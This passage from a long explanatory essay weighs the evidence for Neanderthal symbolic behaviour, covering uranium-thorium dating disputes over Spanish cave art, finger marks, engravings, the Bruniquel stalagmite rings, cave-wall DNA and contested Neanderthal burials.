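thorium/uranium activity ratio = 1 − e^(−λt)

Activity is the number of atoms that decay in a given time, *t* is the age in years, and λ is the decay rate of thorium-230, about 9.17 × 10⁻⁶ per year. The ratio starts at 0 and rises towards 1. After about 500,000 years, it is too close to 1 for the method to work. Laboratories use a longer equation that accounts for an initial imbalance between two forms of uranium.

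Suppose a laboratory measures a thorium-to-uranium ratio of 0.45. The formula gives an age of about 65,000 years, long before modern humans are known to have reached Spain. But uranium dissolves easily, and water may recently have washed a third of it out of the crust while leaving the thorium behind. The ratio before the loss would then have been two thirds of 0.45, or 0.30, and the true age would be about 39,000 years, when modern humans were already in Spain. A loss soon after the crust formed would matter much less, because most of the thorium would have built up afterwards from the remaining uranium. Specialists call a crust that exchanges uranium with its surroundings an open system.

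Clay and dust can also make a crust look too old, because they add thorium of their own. Laboratories use thorium-232, a form that doesn't come from the decay of uranium, to estimate how much thorium was added this way, and then subtract it.

### Red marks in three Spanish caves

In 2018 Dirk Hoffmann, Alistair Pike and colleagues published minimum ages of about 65,000 years for red marks in three Spanish caves. The marks were a ladder-like rectangular sign at La Pasiega in the north, a hand stencil at Maltravieso in the west, and red colouring on a stalagmite formation at Ardales in the south. The team scraped away the mineral crust over the marks in stages and dated each layer separately. They concluded that Neanderthals had made the marks, because modern humans were not known in Spain until some 20,000 years later.

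Maxime Aubert and colleagues raised an early objection in *Early dates for 'Neanderthal cave art' may be wrong* (2018), arguing that the crusts might not lie over the paint. They argued that an artist could have painted on top of existing calcite and the exposed paint could later have weathered away, in which case the calcite would be older than the art. They also suggested that the red colouring at Ardales could be natural.

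In *Still no archaeological evidence that Neanderthals created Iberian cave art*, a larger group of 44 specialists (White, Bosinski and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on uranium loss. They listed 29 dated crusts from La Pasiega. The crust over the left side of the rectangle was dated to 79,700 years, or at least 64,800 after allowing for error. The second-oldest crust in the cave was only 22,900 years old, and one over the right side of the same rectangle was about 3,100. White and colleagues asked why one crust should have stopped growing 50,000 years ago when most of its neighbours, which look just like it, began growing within the last 12,000 years.

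If every date is sound, the paint must be older than the oldest crust on top of it, so the younger crusts don't prove the oldest date wrong. But if water has leached uranium from a few crusts, those crusts will look older than they are, and the oldest date is likely to have the largest error. A crust that formed 42,000 years ago would need to lose about 30 percent of its uranium to look 65,000 years old.

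Paul Pettitt, a member of Hoffmann's team, replied in Science News' *Dating questions challenge whether Neandertals drew Spanish cave art* that the ages rose from the outer layers to the inner ones, as they should if no uranium had escaped. This is good evidence against patchy leaching, which would tend to put the layers out of order. It is much weaker evidence against even leaching. The simplified formula shows what would happen if three layers each recently lost a third of their uranium:

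| True age of layer | Apparent age |
|---|---|
| 20,000 years | 32,000 years |
| 30,000 years | 49,000 years |
| 39,000 years | 65,000 years |

The layers are still in the right order, but all three look more than 50 percent too old.

White and colleagues also argued that three-part rectangles like the one at La Pasiega usually belong to a much later period. Radiocarbon dates put examples at Altamira and Las Chimeneas, two other caves in northern Spain, at about 18,700 and 16,900 years ago. They added that none of more than 130 radiocarbon dates on cave paintings is older than 38,000 years, though the method can reach back to 50,000. The similar signs are some evidence for a later date. The lack of older radiocarbon dates is weaker evidence, because red ochre can't be dated this way and the marks credited to Neanderthals are red.

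### One hand at Maltravieso

The hand stencil matters most of the three because it can't be mistaken for a natural stain. Someone pressed a palm to the wall and blew or spat red pigment around it. Maltravieso has about 60 hand marks. Standish, Pettitt and colleagues published dates for 22 crust samples from the cave in *The age of hand stencils in Maltravieso cave (Extremadura, Spain)*. Only one stencil has a minimum age clearly older than the arrival of modern humans in Spain. The team sampled it in two rounds, returning to two of the original spots in the second.

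| Place on the stencil | First minimum age (years) | Minimum age in the second round (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Spot with the oldest date | 66,700 | 46,600 |
| Spot with the second-oldest date | 55,200 | 30,500 |
| Three other original spots | 35,300, 23,100 and 14,700 | not resampled |
| Two new spots | – | 39,100 and 22,800 |

The team did the second round partly to answer Aubert. They widened the original holes to try to show that the pigment under the crust continued into the visible hand. They say the wider holes also took in calcite that had formed later, which would explain the younger results. This explanation is reasonable, and 46,600 years is still slightly before the earliest good evidence of modern humans in Spain. But it also means that nobody has reproduced the two oldest dates, and the case for a Neanderthal hand depends on two spots a short distance apart.

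Standish and colleagues looked for signs of leaching elsewhere in the cave. In one crust, the dates of seven successive layers were in the right order, though the team couldn't show that this crust lay over paint. In another, the outer layer seemed about 5,000 years older than the inner one. The team attributed this to the knobbly way such crusts grow, but acknowledged that slight leaching was possible. Both sides also cite a broken stalagmite from the cave. White and colleagues treat it as an example of an open system. Standish and colleagues found that the dates of its six layers were in the right order when they corrected for dirt using sediment from the cave floor, but that one layer was out of order when they used a standard textbook correction.

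If the date is right, the hand's location may also be a clue to its purpose. The hand is under a low overhang about a metre above the present floor, deep in the cave and well away from daylight. Visitors would probably have missed it, so it seems unlikely to have been a message to strangers. Standish and colleagues think it was more private, perhaps connected with ritual. They have no direct evidence for ritual, but whoever made the hand would have needed to carry a light and pigment there.

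### Nerja and the renewed criticism

Georges Sauvet, one of the 44 critics, argued in March 2026 that nobody should accept a uranium-thorium date for rock art without checking it by another method. His best example comes from Nerja, a cave on Spain's south coast, where a calcite layer gave a uranium-thorium age of 119,000 years but a charcoal mark in the same artwork gave a radiocarbon age of only about 19,000. Live Science's *Scientists claimed the world's oldest rock art is 67,800 years old* covers his argument.

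Contamination is unlikely to explain such a young radiocarbon date, because modern material would have to supply about a tenth of the carbon in the charcoal to make a 119,000-year-old mark look 19,000 years old. Uranium loss could explain the gap only if a 19,000-year-old crust had lost about three quarters of its uranium. That is a lot, but the researchers who studied Nerja in 2020 found other signs of uranium loss. According to Archaeology Wiki, samples with less uranium appeared older, as leaching would cause. The mismatch is also less decisive if the crust and the charcoal belong to different parts of the picture, since someone may have added the charcoal to much older art.

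Nerja shows that uranium–thorium dates from crusts over Spanish cave art can be badly wrong, but it doesn't show that the Maltravieso dates are wrong, because water, rock and drainage differ from cave to cave. Bednarik (2022), in *The dating of rock art and bone by the uranium–thorium method*, concluded more generally that the thin calcite layers over rock art may often gain or lose uranium or thorium after they form, which can distort their dates.

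The same doubts apply to art that archaeologists credit to modern humans. In January 2026 Adhi Agus Oktaviana, Maxime Aubert and colleagues published a minimum age of 67,800 years for a hand stencil on Muna Island in Indonesia, also from uranium-thorium dating. Sauvet questions the Indonesian dates too. Four slices through the crust over a painted pig on Sulawesi gave nearly the same age, which he takes as a sign of leaching through the whole crust, according to Ancient Art Archive's *Questions About the World’s Oldest Cave Art Dates*. The Indonesian team replies that it maps the uranium with a laser before choosing where to measure, and that leaching would scatter the results. Mapping the uranium is a better check than layer order alone, and the Spanish samples would be more convincing if researchers tested them in the same way. Until then, the chance that the Maltravieso hand is 65,000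 years old seems close to even.

### Finger marks in a sealed cave

At La Roche-Cotard, in the Loire valley in central France, the evidence doesn't depend on crusts. People drew their fingers across the soft, sandy limestone walls, leaving groups of lines and dots. River silt and soil from the slope above later blocked the entrance, and nobody could get in until quarrymen exposed it in 1846.

Marquet, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *The earliest unambiguous Neanderthal engravings on cave walls*, dated this sediment by luminescence. Buried grains of sand slowly store energy from natural radioactivity, and sunlight releases it, so the amount stored shows how long a grain has been in the dark. They concluded from 50 such measurements, inside and around the cave, that the entrance had closed at least 57,000 years ago, give or take 3,000. Every tool found in the cave is Mousterian, the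 usual Neanderthal industry.

The team had to distinguish the finger marks from other damage. Animals had clawed the walls and rubbed them smooth with their fur, and metal tools had left scars, probably in 1912, when the owner dug out nearly all the sediment. They compared the marks with experimental ones and concluded that people had made them with their fingers and arranged them deliberately.

The main weakness in attributing the marks at La Roche-Cotard to Neanderthals is that someone could have run a finger along the wall between 1846 and the 1970s, when archaeologists first noticed the marks. However, visits seem to have been rare in those years, and several rock art specialists judged the marks ancient. Quarrying had also removed much of the sediment that once covered the slope, so the researchers had to work out when the cave closed from the sediment that remained nearby. Modern humans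 could also have made the marks before the cave closed, but this is less likely. Even if the milk tooth from Grotte Mandrin is theirs, its date is at the very edge of the error range for the cave's closing, and they left no recognisable tools at La Roche-Cotard.

It is easier to accept that Neanderthals made these marks than to say what they mean. A person can leave a line on a soft wall just by touching it, and children do this for fun. An orderly group of lines suggests more attention, but its maker may only have found the pattern pleasing.

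### Lines cut into rock and bone

The engraving in Gorham's Cave, Gibraltar, took more effort. In 2014 Joaquín Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues described a crosshatched pattern of deep grooves in the bedrock floor. Their experiments with stone tools suggested that the maker had cut it with about 190 to 320 strokes, repeatedly following the same lines. Cutting hide on the rock left a different kind of mark, so the grooves are unlikely to be a by-product of some other task.

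A layer with Mousterian tools, more than 39,000 years old, covered the engraving. The engraving is therefore at least that old, and White and colleagues called it only "possibly" Mousterian. Modern humans were already elsewhere in Europe by 39,000 years ago, so the case for a Neanderthal maker depends on the tools in the layer above. That case is good because nobody has found earlier modern human tools in that part of the cave, but it would be stronger if the layer were 20,000 years older.

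The incised bone from Einhornhöhle, a cave in northern Germany, is easier to date. Dirk Leder and colleagues reported in 2021 that someone had cut a row of stacked chevrons into the toe bone of a giant deer, with shorter lines along another side. Radiocarbon dating of the bone itself gave an age of about 51,000 years. Contamination would probably have made it look younger, so the real age is unlikely to be much less. The cuts are too regular and in the wrong place for butchery, and they serve no obvious practical purpose.

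When the find was published, Silvia Bello, who studies cut marks on bone, pointed out that modern humans and Neanderthals had interbred before the object was made, so they could also have exchanged ideas. This can't be ruled out, but there is no sign of modern humans in northern Germany at that date. As with the pendants, borrowing the idea wouldn't by itself be evidence against the maker's ability.

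A few other objects have marks that look deliberate, including a raven bone from Crimea with evenly spaced notches and an engraved piece of flint, about 50,000 years old, from Quneitra in the Golan Heights. Neanderthals and modern humans both lived in the region around Quneitra, so either could have engraved the flint.

### The stalagmite rings of Bruniquel

More than 300 metres inside Bruniquel Cave, in southwestern France, people broke stalagmites and arranged the pieces in two rings, the larger nearly 7 metres across. The roughly 400 pieces weigh more than 2 tonnes, and fires have reddened and blackened some of them. In 2016, Jacques Jaubert and colleagues dated the structure to about 176,000 years ago.

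The rings were also dated by uranium-thorium, but the case for their age is much stronger than for that of the cave paintings. The team dated calcite from the broken stalagmites, which formed before the rings were built, and calcite that grew over the pieces afterwards, so the two sets of dates closely bracket the building work. Stalagmites are also thick and dense, and even Sauvet doesn't object to dating large ones this way. Correcting for leaching could hardly lower the date enough for modern humans to have built the rings. If the calcite had recently lost a third of its uranium, the simplified formula would still make them about 83,000 years old.

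Neanderthals or their close ancestors are the only people known to have lived in France at that time. A skull from Apidima in Greece may show that a few modern humans had reached southeastern Europe by 210,000 years ago, but researchers dispute its identification, and no evidence connects them with Bruniquel.

People must have built the rings, because bears used caves and could have knocked over stalagmites, but they don't arrange them in rings and light fires on them. The builders had to carry light a long way underground, keep it burning, and move heavy pieces to an agreed place, probably as a group. This is strong evidence of planning and cooperation. It is not clearly evidence of symbols, because the purpose of the rings is unknown. They could have marked a sacred place or just been somewhere to sit around a fire. However, it is hard to see why anyone would go so far underground just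 to sit around a fire, and archaeologists have yet to suggest a convincing practical use.

### Looking for the painter's DNA

Painters who spat pigment onto a cave wall or touched it with sweaty hands may have left DNA in the paint. *Investigating ancient human DNA preservation on cave walls and in rock art* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for such DNA in 24 panels of rock art from 11 caves in Spain and Portugal, with unpainted wall nearby tested for comparison. Old DNA has characteristic chemical damage at the ends of its strands, which helps to distinguish it from DNA left by modern visitors.

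*For The First Time, Ancient Human DNA Has Been Found Preserved* (Farkas, 2026) reports that 5 of 120 samples contained ancient human DNA, four of them from unpainted wall. The only painted sample to yield any was a piece of coloured crust from Escoural in Portugal. All the DNA came from modern humans. At Covarón, in northern Spain, it resembled that of hunter-gatherers who lived between about 16,700 and 5,200 years ago.

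Two of the Escoural samples, one painted and one not, contained human DNA but no DNA from large animals. Cave sediment nearly always contains animal DNA, so the researchers think people left these traces directly, by touching the wall or perhaps by spitting. The other three samples contained both human and animal DNA, which suggests that water or dirty hands carried sediment onto the wall.

None of this identifies a painter. The person who touched the Escoural crust may have done so thousands of years after the paint dried, as someone evidently did with the bare wall nearby. The team later took more material from the same painted panel but found no more ancient human DNA. They also found none inside a hollow bird bone from Altamira, where saliva seemed most likely because someone had probably used the bone to blow pigment.

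The lack of Neanderthal DNA isn't evidence against Neanderthal painters either, because 23 of the 24 panels had no detectable ancient human DNA of any kind. The researchers sampled two hand stencils at Maltravieso, but DNA preservation there seems to be poor, since two animal bones from the cave had no ancient DNA left. The method can detect Neanderthal DNA, which the same team found in the floor sediment of Cudón, a cave with rock art in northern Spain.

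National Geographic's *The debate over who made the earliest cave art is heating up* (2026) reports that researchers hope DNA will eventually settle who made the oldest marks. To link DNA to a painter, researchers would need to find it repeatedly in the pigment but not in the rock beneath or the crust above. Neanderthal DNA found only in the paint would be very hard to explain unless a Neanderthal had applied it. Modern human DNA would need more careful interpretation, because visitors have been touching these walls for over 40,000 years.

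### If the crust dates are wrong

If every disputed crust date were wrong, the rectangle at La Pasiega, the hand at Maltravieso and the red marks at Ardales would probably be the work of modern humans, and there would be no good evidence that Neanderthals painted cave walls. This would not affect the evidence from the finger marks at La Roche-Cotard, the crosshatching in Gorham's Cave, the Einhornhöhle bone or the rings at Bruniquel. It would still be clear that Neanderthals went deep into caves, and very likely that they made patterns for no practical reason.

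In *What did Neanderthal visual culture mean?*, John Hawks says the painted walls have received too much attention. He points out that Neanderthals used pigment often and probably wore it on their skin, so red marks on a wall would be neither surprising nor especially important. One more use of pigment would indeed add little, but whether Neanderthals made the hand stencil still matters, because it is the only one of these marks with a recognisable subject. The others are abstract, and no two are much alike. The same design at several sites would be better evidence of a shared convention than any single engraving. The lack of a repeated design fits the idea that small, scattered groups had little reason to copy one another's art, but it also fits the possibility that Neanderthals made patterns without giving them a meaning.

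No Neanderthal site has produced a picture of an animal or a person, while modern humans were carving figurines in southern Germany about 40,000 years ago and painting lions and horses at Chauvet, in southern France, about 36,000 years ago. Standish and colleagues accept this contrast as a working assumption but see no reason to infer a cognitive difference from it. The history of modern humans partly supports them. People at Blombos in South Africa were engraving abstract patterns about 77,000 years ago, but the oldest known animal pictures from Africa, on stone slabs from a Namibian cave, are only about 30,000 years old. Modern humans apparently went a very long time without making lasting pictures, or at least any that archaeologists have found.

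Whether only modern humans drew animals may depend on La Pasiega. The disputed rectangle there contains drawings of parts of animals, which Henri Breuil and his colleagues thought in 1913 were older than the rectangle. If they were right and the rectangle is more than 64,800 years old, Neanderthals drew animals too. White and colleagues consider this a reason to doubt the date, and have called for a detailed study of the order in which the lines were drawn.

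## Burials and the treatment of the dead

Excavators have found many Neanderthal skeletons, some nearly complete. Since 1908, archaeologists have often interpreted the best-preserved ones as burials, and burial as a sign that Neanderthals thought about death much as people do now. This view combines three claims: that someone deliberately placed the body, that the act had a ritual meaning, and that such a ritual requires symbolic thought.

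People can place a body deliberately without any ritual. A Neanderthal family might have covered a body to keep hyenas away, to get rid of the smell, or because they couldn't bear to look at it. Pomeroy, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Issues of theory and method in the analysis of Paleolithic mortuary behavior*, use "mortuary behaviour" for anything animals or people do with the dead of their own kind, and keep "funerary behaviour" for ritual or symbolic acts. Chimpanzee mothers carry dead infants for up to about 70 days, gorillas have covered bodies with leaves, and termites cover corpses. Showing that a ritual took place is much harder than showing that it was symbolic, because a ritual whose meaning the participants share is symbolic by definition.

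### Recognising a grave

To show that someone buried a body, excavators look for a pit that cuts into older layers and contains sediment unlike its surroundings. They also check whether the bones still lie as they did in life. A body comes apart as it rots, so a hand with its finger bones in order probably went into the ground with flesh on it. Bones without tooth marks or weathering cracks also suggest that something covered the body quickly.

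Natural processes can produce all of these signs. Caves have natural hollows, and a sick person may crawl into one, die there and be covered by sliding sediment. Robert Gargett argued in 1989 that such processes could account for the supposed Neanderthal burials. Real graves can also lack these signs. Pomeroy and colleagues expect that people with simple digging tools dug shallow scoops rather than deep, straight-sided shafts. If they refilled a scoop with the same earth, its edges would be very hard to see.

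As Pettitt explains in *The Neanderthal dead*, Gargett also complained that archaeologists applied a double standard by assuming that people had placed modern human skeletons on purpose. But Gargett's own standard may be too strict. Anna Belfer-Cohen and Erella Hovers replied that it would leave burial unproven even among the Natufians, who lived in the Levant until about 11,500 years ago and whose graves hardly anyone doubts.

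João Zilhão makes a more general case for Neanderthal burial in *Lower and Middle Palaeolithic Mortuary Behaviours and the Origins of Ritual Burial* (2015). He argues that if natural processes had preserved whole Neanderthal skeletons, they should also have preserved whole skeletons of foxes, wolves and hyenas in the same deposits, and of people in earlier ones. Zilhão says they did not. The argument is good because it doesn't rely on any single grave, but it requires careful counts of animal skeletons, and Pomeroy and colleagues note that little such work has been done at Shanidar, one of the most important sites.

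### La Chapelle-aux-Saints

The first famous case is the old man of La Chapelle-aux-Saints, whose deformities misled early scholars about Neanderthals in general. In 1908 the Bouyssonie brothers found his skeleton in a roughly rectangular hollow in the cave floor, about 1.5 metres long, 1 metre wide and 30 centimetres deep. They described the hollow as having straight walls and a flat bottom, and concluded that someone had dug it as a grave.

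William Rendu and his team returned to the site, found the hollow again and argued in *Evidence supporting an intentional Neandertal burial at La Chapelle-aux-Saints* (Rendu, Beauval and colleagues, 2014) that it was not a natural feature of the floor. They also re-examined the bones and found that the old man's had few cracks, no smoothing from weather and no damage by animals, while the reindeer and bison bones from the site were in worse condition. They concluded that people had covered him soon after he died. But they found no tool marks or other conclusive traces of digging, according to Live Science's *Neanderthals May Have Intentionally Buried Their Dead*.

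In *A critical look at evidence from La Chapelle-aux-Saints* (2015), Dibble, Aldeias and colleagues concluded that each piece of this evidence either failed to meet the criteria for a burial or fitted other explanations equally well. They called the case "ambiguous, at best". In *Let the dead speak* (2016), Rendu, Beauval and colleagues replied that the critics had misread the Bouyssonies' reports, that their alternative explanations could not all be true at once, and that their criteria would reject many burials from other periods.

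The last of these replies shows that the critics' standard is so strict that failing it does not disprove a burial, but failing it is not evidence for one either. The condition of the bones is better evidence than the hollow, because something clearly protected the old man's bones and not the animals'. A natural hollow that filled quickly could have protected them, and the 1908 excavation removed the sediment that might have settled the question. Burial still seems the more likely explanation, but not by enough to base much on it.

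The sceptics have had more success with Roc de Marsal, also in southwestern France. Excavators found a child's skeleton there in 1961, in what nearly everyone accepted was a dug pit. Sandgathe and Dibble, in *The Roc de Marsal Neandertal child*, used new excavations and the original descriptions to cast serious doubt on whether the pit was dug. Even Zilhão, who is critical of the sceptics, grants that the new evidence can be read as leaving this burial unconfirmed.

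### A child at La Ferrassie

La Ferrassie, a rock shelter in the same region, contained the partial or complete skeletons of seven Neanderthals, two adults and five children. Archaeologists found most of them early in the twentieth century and recorded them poorly. The exception is La Ferrassie 8, a child of about two, excavated in 1970 and 1973. Balzeau, Turq and colleagues (2020), in *Pluridisciplinary evidence for burial for the La Ferrassie 8 Neandertal child*, searched the excavators' notebooks and museum boxes, dated the bones and sediment, and dug beside the original excavation.

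The layer around the child contained almost nothing else. The remains also sloped down to the west, with the head about 30 centimetres higher than the pelvis, although the layers there slope the other way. The dates were the strongest evidence.

| Material dated | Method | Age (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Animal bones from the layer above | Radiocarbon | 49,100–42,500 |
| Animal bones found with the child | Radiocarbon | 45,500–39,500 |
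| Neanderthal bone found with the child | Radiocarbon | 41,700–40,800 |
| Sediment at the child's depth | Luminescence | about 60,000 or 66,000, depending on the calculation |

Deeper bones are normally older, but here the Neanderthal child's bone is younger than the bones above it and roughly 20,000 years younger than the sediment around it. This is what one would expect if someone had dug into older ground to bury the body. The child's bones have no tooth marks, cuts or burns, while some of the animal bones beside them have all three. Balzeau and colleagues suggest that these animal bones were lying on the ground and fell into the pit as people dug or filled it.

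Nobody saw the edges of a pit, though. Apart from four finger bones, the child's arms and legs are missing, and the remaining bones are spread over a longer area than the head and trunk of a two-year-old would cover. The dated bone is a Neanderthal's, but Balzeau and colleagues assume it is this child's because that is the simplest explanation. A natural gully cut into the old sediment could also have produced the odd dates, but it would have had to carry in a child's fragile vertebrae without scattering or damaging them much. A burial is therefore more plausible. The evidence for burial is stronger here than at La Chapelle because several independent measurements support it.

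### From flowers to a cluster of bodies at Shanidar

Ralph Solecki excavated the remains of ten Neanderthals at Shanidar Cave, in Iraqi Kurdistan, between 1951 and 1960. Soil around one of them, Shanidar 4, contained clumps of pollen. Solecki and the pollen specialist Arlette Leroi-Gourhan concluded that mourners had laid the man on flowers, and the "flower burial" became the best-known evidence of Neanderthal emotion.

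Jeffrey Sommer suggested in 1999 that burrowing rodents had carried the flowers into Shanidar. In 2023 Chris Hunt and colleagues proposed burrowing bees instead. Some clumps contained pollen from more than one kind of plant. Whole flowers laid in a grave would not explain this, but a bee that visits several kinds of flower and stocks a nest in the ground could easily leave such a mixture. Hunt belongs to the team now digging at Shanidar, so some of the researchers who reject the idea that flowers were laid in the grave also argue that people placed the bodies there.

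Pomeroy, Hunt and colleagues (2026) base their case for Neanderthal funerary behaviour at Shanidar Cave on where the bodies lay. In *Evidence for funerary behaviour and lethal trauma in a new Neanderthal individual*, they count at least four adults and an infant in a space about 1.5 metres long, 1 metre wide and 1 metre deep, directly behind a tall fallen boulder. All date to roughly 75,000 to 70,000 years ago. The bodies did not all arrive at once, because layers of sediment separate some of them and later bodies disturbed earlier ones. In most cases the previous body had not fully decomposed when the next was added, which suggests that the people involved could have remembered the earlier deaths. Someone apparently scooped out a shallow hollow for one of the adults, Shanidar Z.

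Pomeroy and colleagues rule out a group that froze while sheltering behind the rock, because the deaths were separate and the climate was mild. Sick people could instead have chosen the same sheltered corner, one after another, and died there. Some of the same researchers accepted in a 2020 review that Neanderthals may have died this way in caves, but the scooped hollow and the lack of scavenger damage on any of the bodies count against it at Shanidar. The evidence for burial is weakest for Shanidar A, the lowest body. It lay about 15 centimetres below Shanidar Z's chest in a natural channel, with no sign of digging, and a flash flood later carried most of it away.

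The team thinks the tight cluster shows that the spot had a special meaning, beyond convenience or affection. The cluster is the best evidence that a Neanderthal group had a customary place for its dead. But the custom could have been practical, because people who had once found soft ground behind an obvious landmark had good reason to use it again. As far as anyone can tell, the custom also did not last. Neanderthals left bodies in the cave on and off over at least 20,000 years, which Pomeroy and colleagues think is far too long for a single burial tradition.

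Both Neanderthals and modern humans seem to have started burying people around 100,000 years ago, in places where they lived. Another explanation, from Zilhão, is that as populations grew and territory began to matter, they used graves to claim a place by showing that their ancestors lay there. In that case burial would be symbolic, but its late appearance would reflect social conditions rather than a change in the brain.

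*Homo naledi*, whose brain was less than half the size of ours, further complicates the link between burial and intelligence. Some researchers argue that it buried its dead in a South African cave. *Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin, Homo naledi, from the late Pleistocene* defends some kind of mortuary behaviour there but acknowledges substantial criticism of the burial claim. If *Homo naledi* did dig graves, then doing so is not evidence of a mind like ours.

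### Horned skulls in Des-Cubierta Cave

The best candidate for a Neanderthal ritual that didn't involve a human body comes from Des-Cubierta, a cave in the mountains north of Madrid. One level contained Mousterian tools, small hearths and the upper skulls of large animals, mostly with horns or antlers. ScienceAlert reports at least 35 animals: 28 cattle or bison, five deer and two rhinoceroses. Most of the limbs, jaws and cheekbones were missing.

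In *A symbolic Neanderthal accumulation of large herbivore crania*, Baquedano and colleagues (2023) worked out from cut and percussion marks that Neanderthals butchered the animals outside, brought the skulls in and then worked on them again, possibly to take out the brains. Skulls occur throughout the level, so they did this repeatedly. The team saw no link with getting food and concluded that the purpose was probably symbolic.

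The Neanderthal skull that workmen found in 1939 at Grotta Guattari in Italy is a good reason for caution about inferring ritual. It apparently lay in a ring of stones, and scholars long took it as evidence of ritual cannibalism. Later researchers found no cut marks on the skull and attributed the damage to hyenas. At Des-Cubierta, the obvious natural explanation to consider was falling rock, which could have carried skulls into the cave or sorted them.

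To test how herbivore skulls accumulated in a cave, Villaescusa, Baquedano and colleagues mapped the skulls and tools and compared their positions with those of fallen rocks (*Towards a formation model of the Neanderthal symbolic accumulation of herbivore crania*, January 2026). The patterns differed, and Lucía Villaescusa told Archaeology that the materials had not entered the cave by the same process (*Scientists Examine Neanderthal Collection of Animal Skulls*). The team thinks Neanderthals placed skulls in particular parts of the cave over generations.

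The new study makes it more likely that Neanderthals brought the skulls into the cave, as the cut marks already suggested, but it can't show why. Brains are fatty food, and people have used them to soften hides. But anyone who only wanted the brain could have broken the skull open outside with the rest of the carcass, and would have had no reason to prefer animals with horns. Keeping the skulls as hunting trophies would explain that preference, but people can keep trophies out of pride, without any ritual. A Neanderthal child's jaw and teeth also come from the cave, but from a different level, so they don't connect the skulls with a funeral.

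### Care for the injured

Several Neanderthals lived for years with serious injuries or disabilities. Shanidar 1, a man who died at about 40, had lost his right forearm, was probably blind in one eye and had bony growths in his ears that would have made him very hard of hearing. Shanidar A survived a blow that split a front tooth lengthwise, and hardened plaque later covered the broken surface. In 2024 Mercedes Conde-Valverde and colleagues described the inner ear of a Neanderthal child from Cova Negra in Spain who lived to at least six. The ear's malformations fit Down syndrome and would have caused deafness and severe dizziness. Survival doesn't always prove that others helped, since a one-armed man can still gather food and wild chimpanzees sometimes survive the loss of a hand. But it is hard to see how the Cova Negra child could have lived so long in a travelling group without years of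 attention. Such care is good evidence of attachment, patience and probably shared food, but weak evidence of intelligence, because a person can feed and wait for a relative without unusual powers of planning or abstraction. Skilled treatment, such as setting a broken bone or stopping heavy bleeding, would be more informative, but a bone that healed by itself can look much the same as one that was set.

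### Numbers and grave goods

Most specialists now accept that Neanderthals sometimes buried their dead, but disagree on how many burials there are. Archaeology's *Did Neanderthals Bury Their Dead?* (2014) mentions about 20 burials found since La Chapelle, all of them seriously questioned, while Reason's *Researchers Say New Evidence Supports Idea Neanderthals Practiced Intentional Burials* puts the number at 40 or more. Pomeroy and colleagues prefer to ask why "some Neanderthals buried some of their dead, some of the time".

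In 2013, Julien Riel-Salvatore and Claudine Gravel-Miguel counted 85 Upper Palaeolithic burials across Europe and Asia, or about 2.4 per thousand years. The rate for Neanderthals is 0.25 to 0.5 per thousand years if their 20 to 40 burials cover about 80,000 years. However, modern humans were more numerous, and their graves are younger and so more likely to survive. An individual Neanderthal may have been about as likely as an individual modern human to receive a burial that archaeologists would find.

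Grave goods differ more clearly. Excavators found objects that look like offerings with a few early modern humans at Skhul and Qafzeh in Israel, and Pomeroy and colleagues reason that excavators working at that time would probably have noticed such objects elsewhere too. The most striking Neanderthal candidate is a limestone slab with small cup-shaped hollows on its underside, which covered a young child at La Ferrassie. Zilhão thinks the only such slab in the site's Neanderthal layers is very unlikely to have fallen onto a grave, marked side down, by chance. But the slab comes from an early excavation, and geologists later found that frost had shaped some of the features the excavators had connected with the skeletons. Mourners may also have left flowers, hides or food that rotted. Hadza and Mbuti funerals would likewise leave little for an archaeologist to find.

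Modern humans did not regularly make rich graves either. Most of the 85 Upper Palaeolithic burials contained only everyday objects, or nothing. The spectacular ones date from thousands of years after the Neanderthals disappeared. Those at Sunghir in Russia, for example, held a man and two children with more than 13,000 ivory beads. The first modern humans in Europe, who replaced the Neanderthals, left very few burials of any kind.

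## Comparing the two populations at the same dates and places

Neanderthals should be compared with modern humans who lived at the same time, most of them in Africa and southwestern Asia. Comparing them with later people mixes up a possible difference between the populations with the effects of later inventions. For example, the ivory beads at Sunghir make its graves much richer than any Neanderthal grave, but the people buried there died thousands of years after the last Neanderthals.

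The comparison is better if both populations also lived in the same region. People on an African coast and people on a cold European plain had different stone, prey and shells available, and their belongings decayed at different rates. Even living on the same continent may not be enough. In *Rethinking the 10,000 year existential overlap of Neanderthals and modern humans* (2024), Genetic Literacy Project asks whether the late Neanderthals of southern Iberia coexisted with modern humans or avoided them in a "last stand" at the edge of Europe.

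### Eleven explanations for the disappearance

Villa and Roebroeks (2014), in *Neandertal Demise*, were the first to systematically compare the Neanderthal record with that of modern humans from the same period, using sites in Africa and southwestern Asia for modern humans and limiting both records to between 200,000 and 40,000 years ago. They then tested eleven published explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance. Two concern a cold climate and the eruption of the Toba volcano. The other nine give modern humans some advantage, such as larger numbers, the use of traps or one of the advantages discussed below.

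| Claimed advantage of modern humans | Evidence offered for it | Villa and Roebroeks's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language and symbols | Engraved ochre and shell beads from Blombos | Neanderthals used pigments, eagle claws and ochre-smeared shells, and getting from any such object to grammar takes a long chain of assumptions |
| Innovation | Short-lived tool industries in southern Africa | Neanderthal industries also varied by region and changed over time |
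| Better weapons | Possible bows or spear-throwers in southern Africa before 60,000 years ago | There is no solid evidence that people leaving Africa had them |
| Broader diet | Plants and aquatic foods | Several Neanderthal sites have aquatic foods, birds, rabbits and plants |
| Complex glue and skill with fire | Compound adhesives, and stone heated before shaping | Neanderthals made birch tar from about 200,000 years ago |
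| Organised camps | Plant bedding at Sibudu, 77,000 to 58,000 years old | Neanderthals had separate activity areas at Kebara and Amud in Israel, and great apes also build beds |
| Larger social networks | Stone carried over long distances | The distances are similar in both records, and archaeologists can rarely tell trade from travel |

They concluded that none of the eleven explanations had adequate archaeological support.

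The evidence on innovation depends heavily on dating. Two southern African industries, the Still Bay and the Howiesons Poort, include finely shaped stone points and small blades. Many archaeologists thought that each lasted less than 10,000 years, which made Neanderthals seem slow to change by comparison. Disputed dates from Diepkloof in South Africa would mean that both industries lasted much longer. But even if the shorter estimates are right, the modern humans who gave up Howiesons Poort tools then used plainer ones for about 20,000 years. Three Neanderthal industries from France and central Europe lasted roughly 30,000 years each. Neanderthal tools therefore changed more slowly, but the difference is too small to suggest that Neanderthals couldn't innovate.

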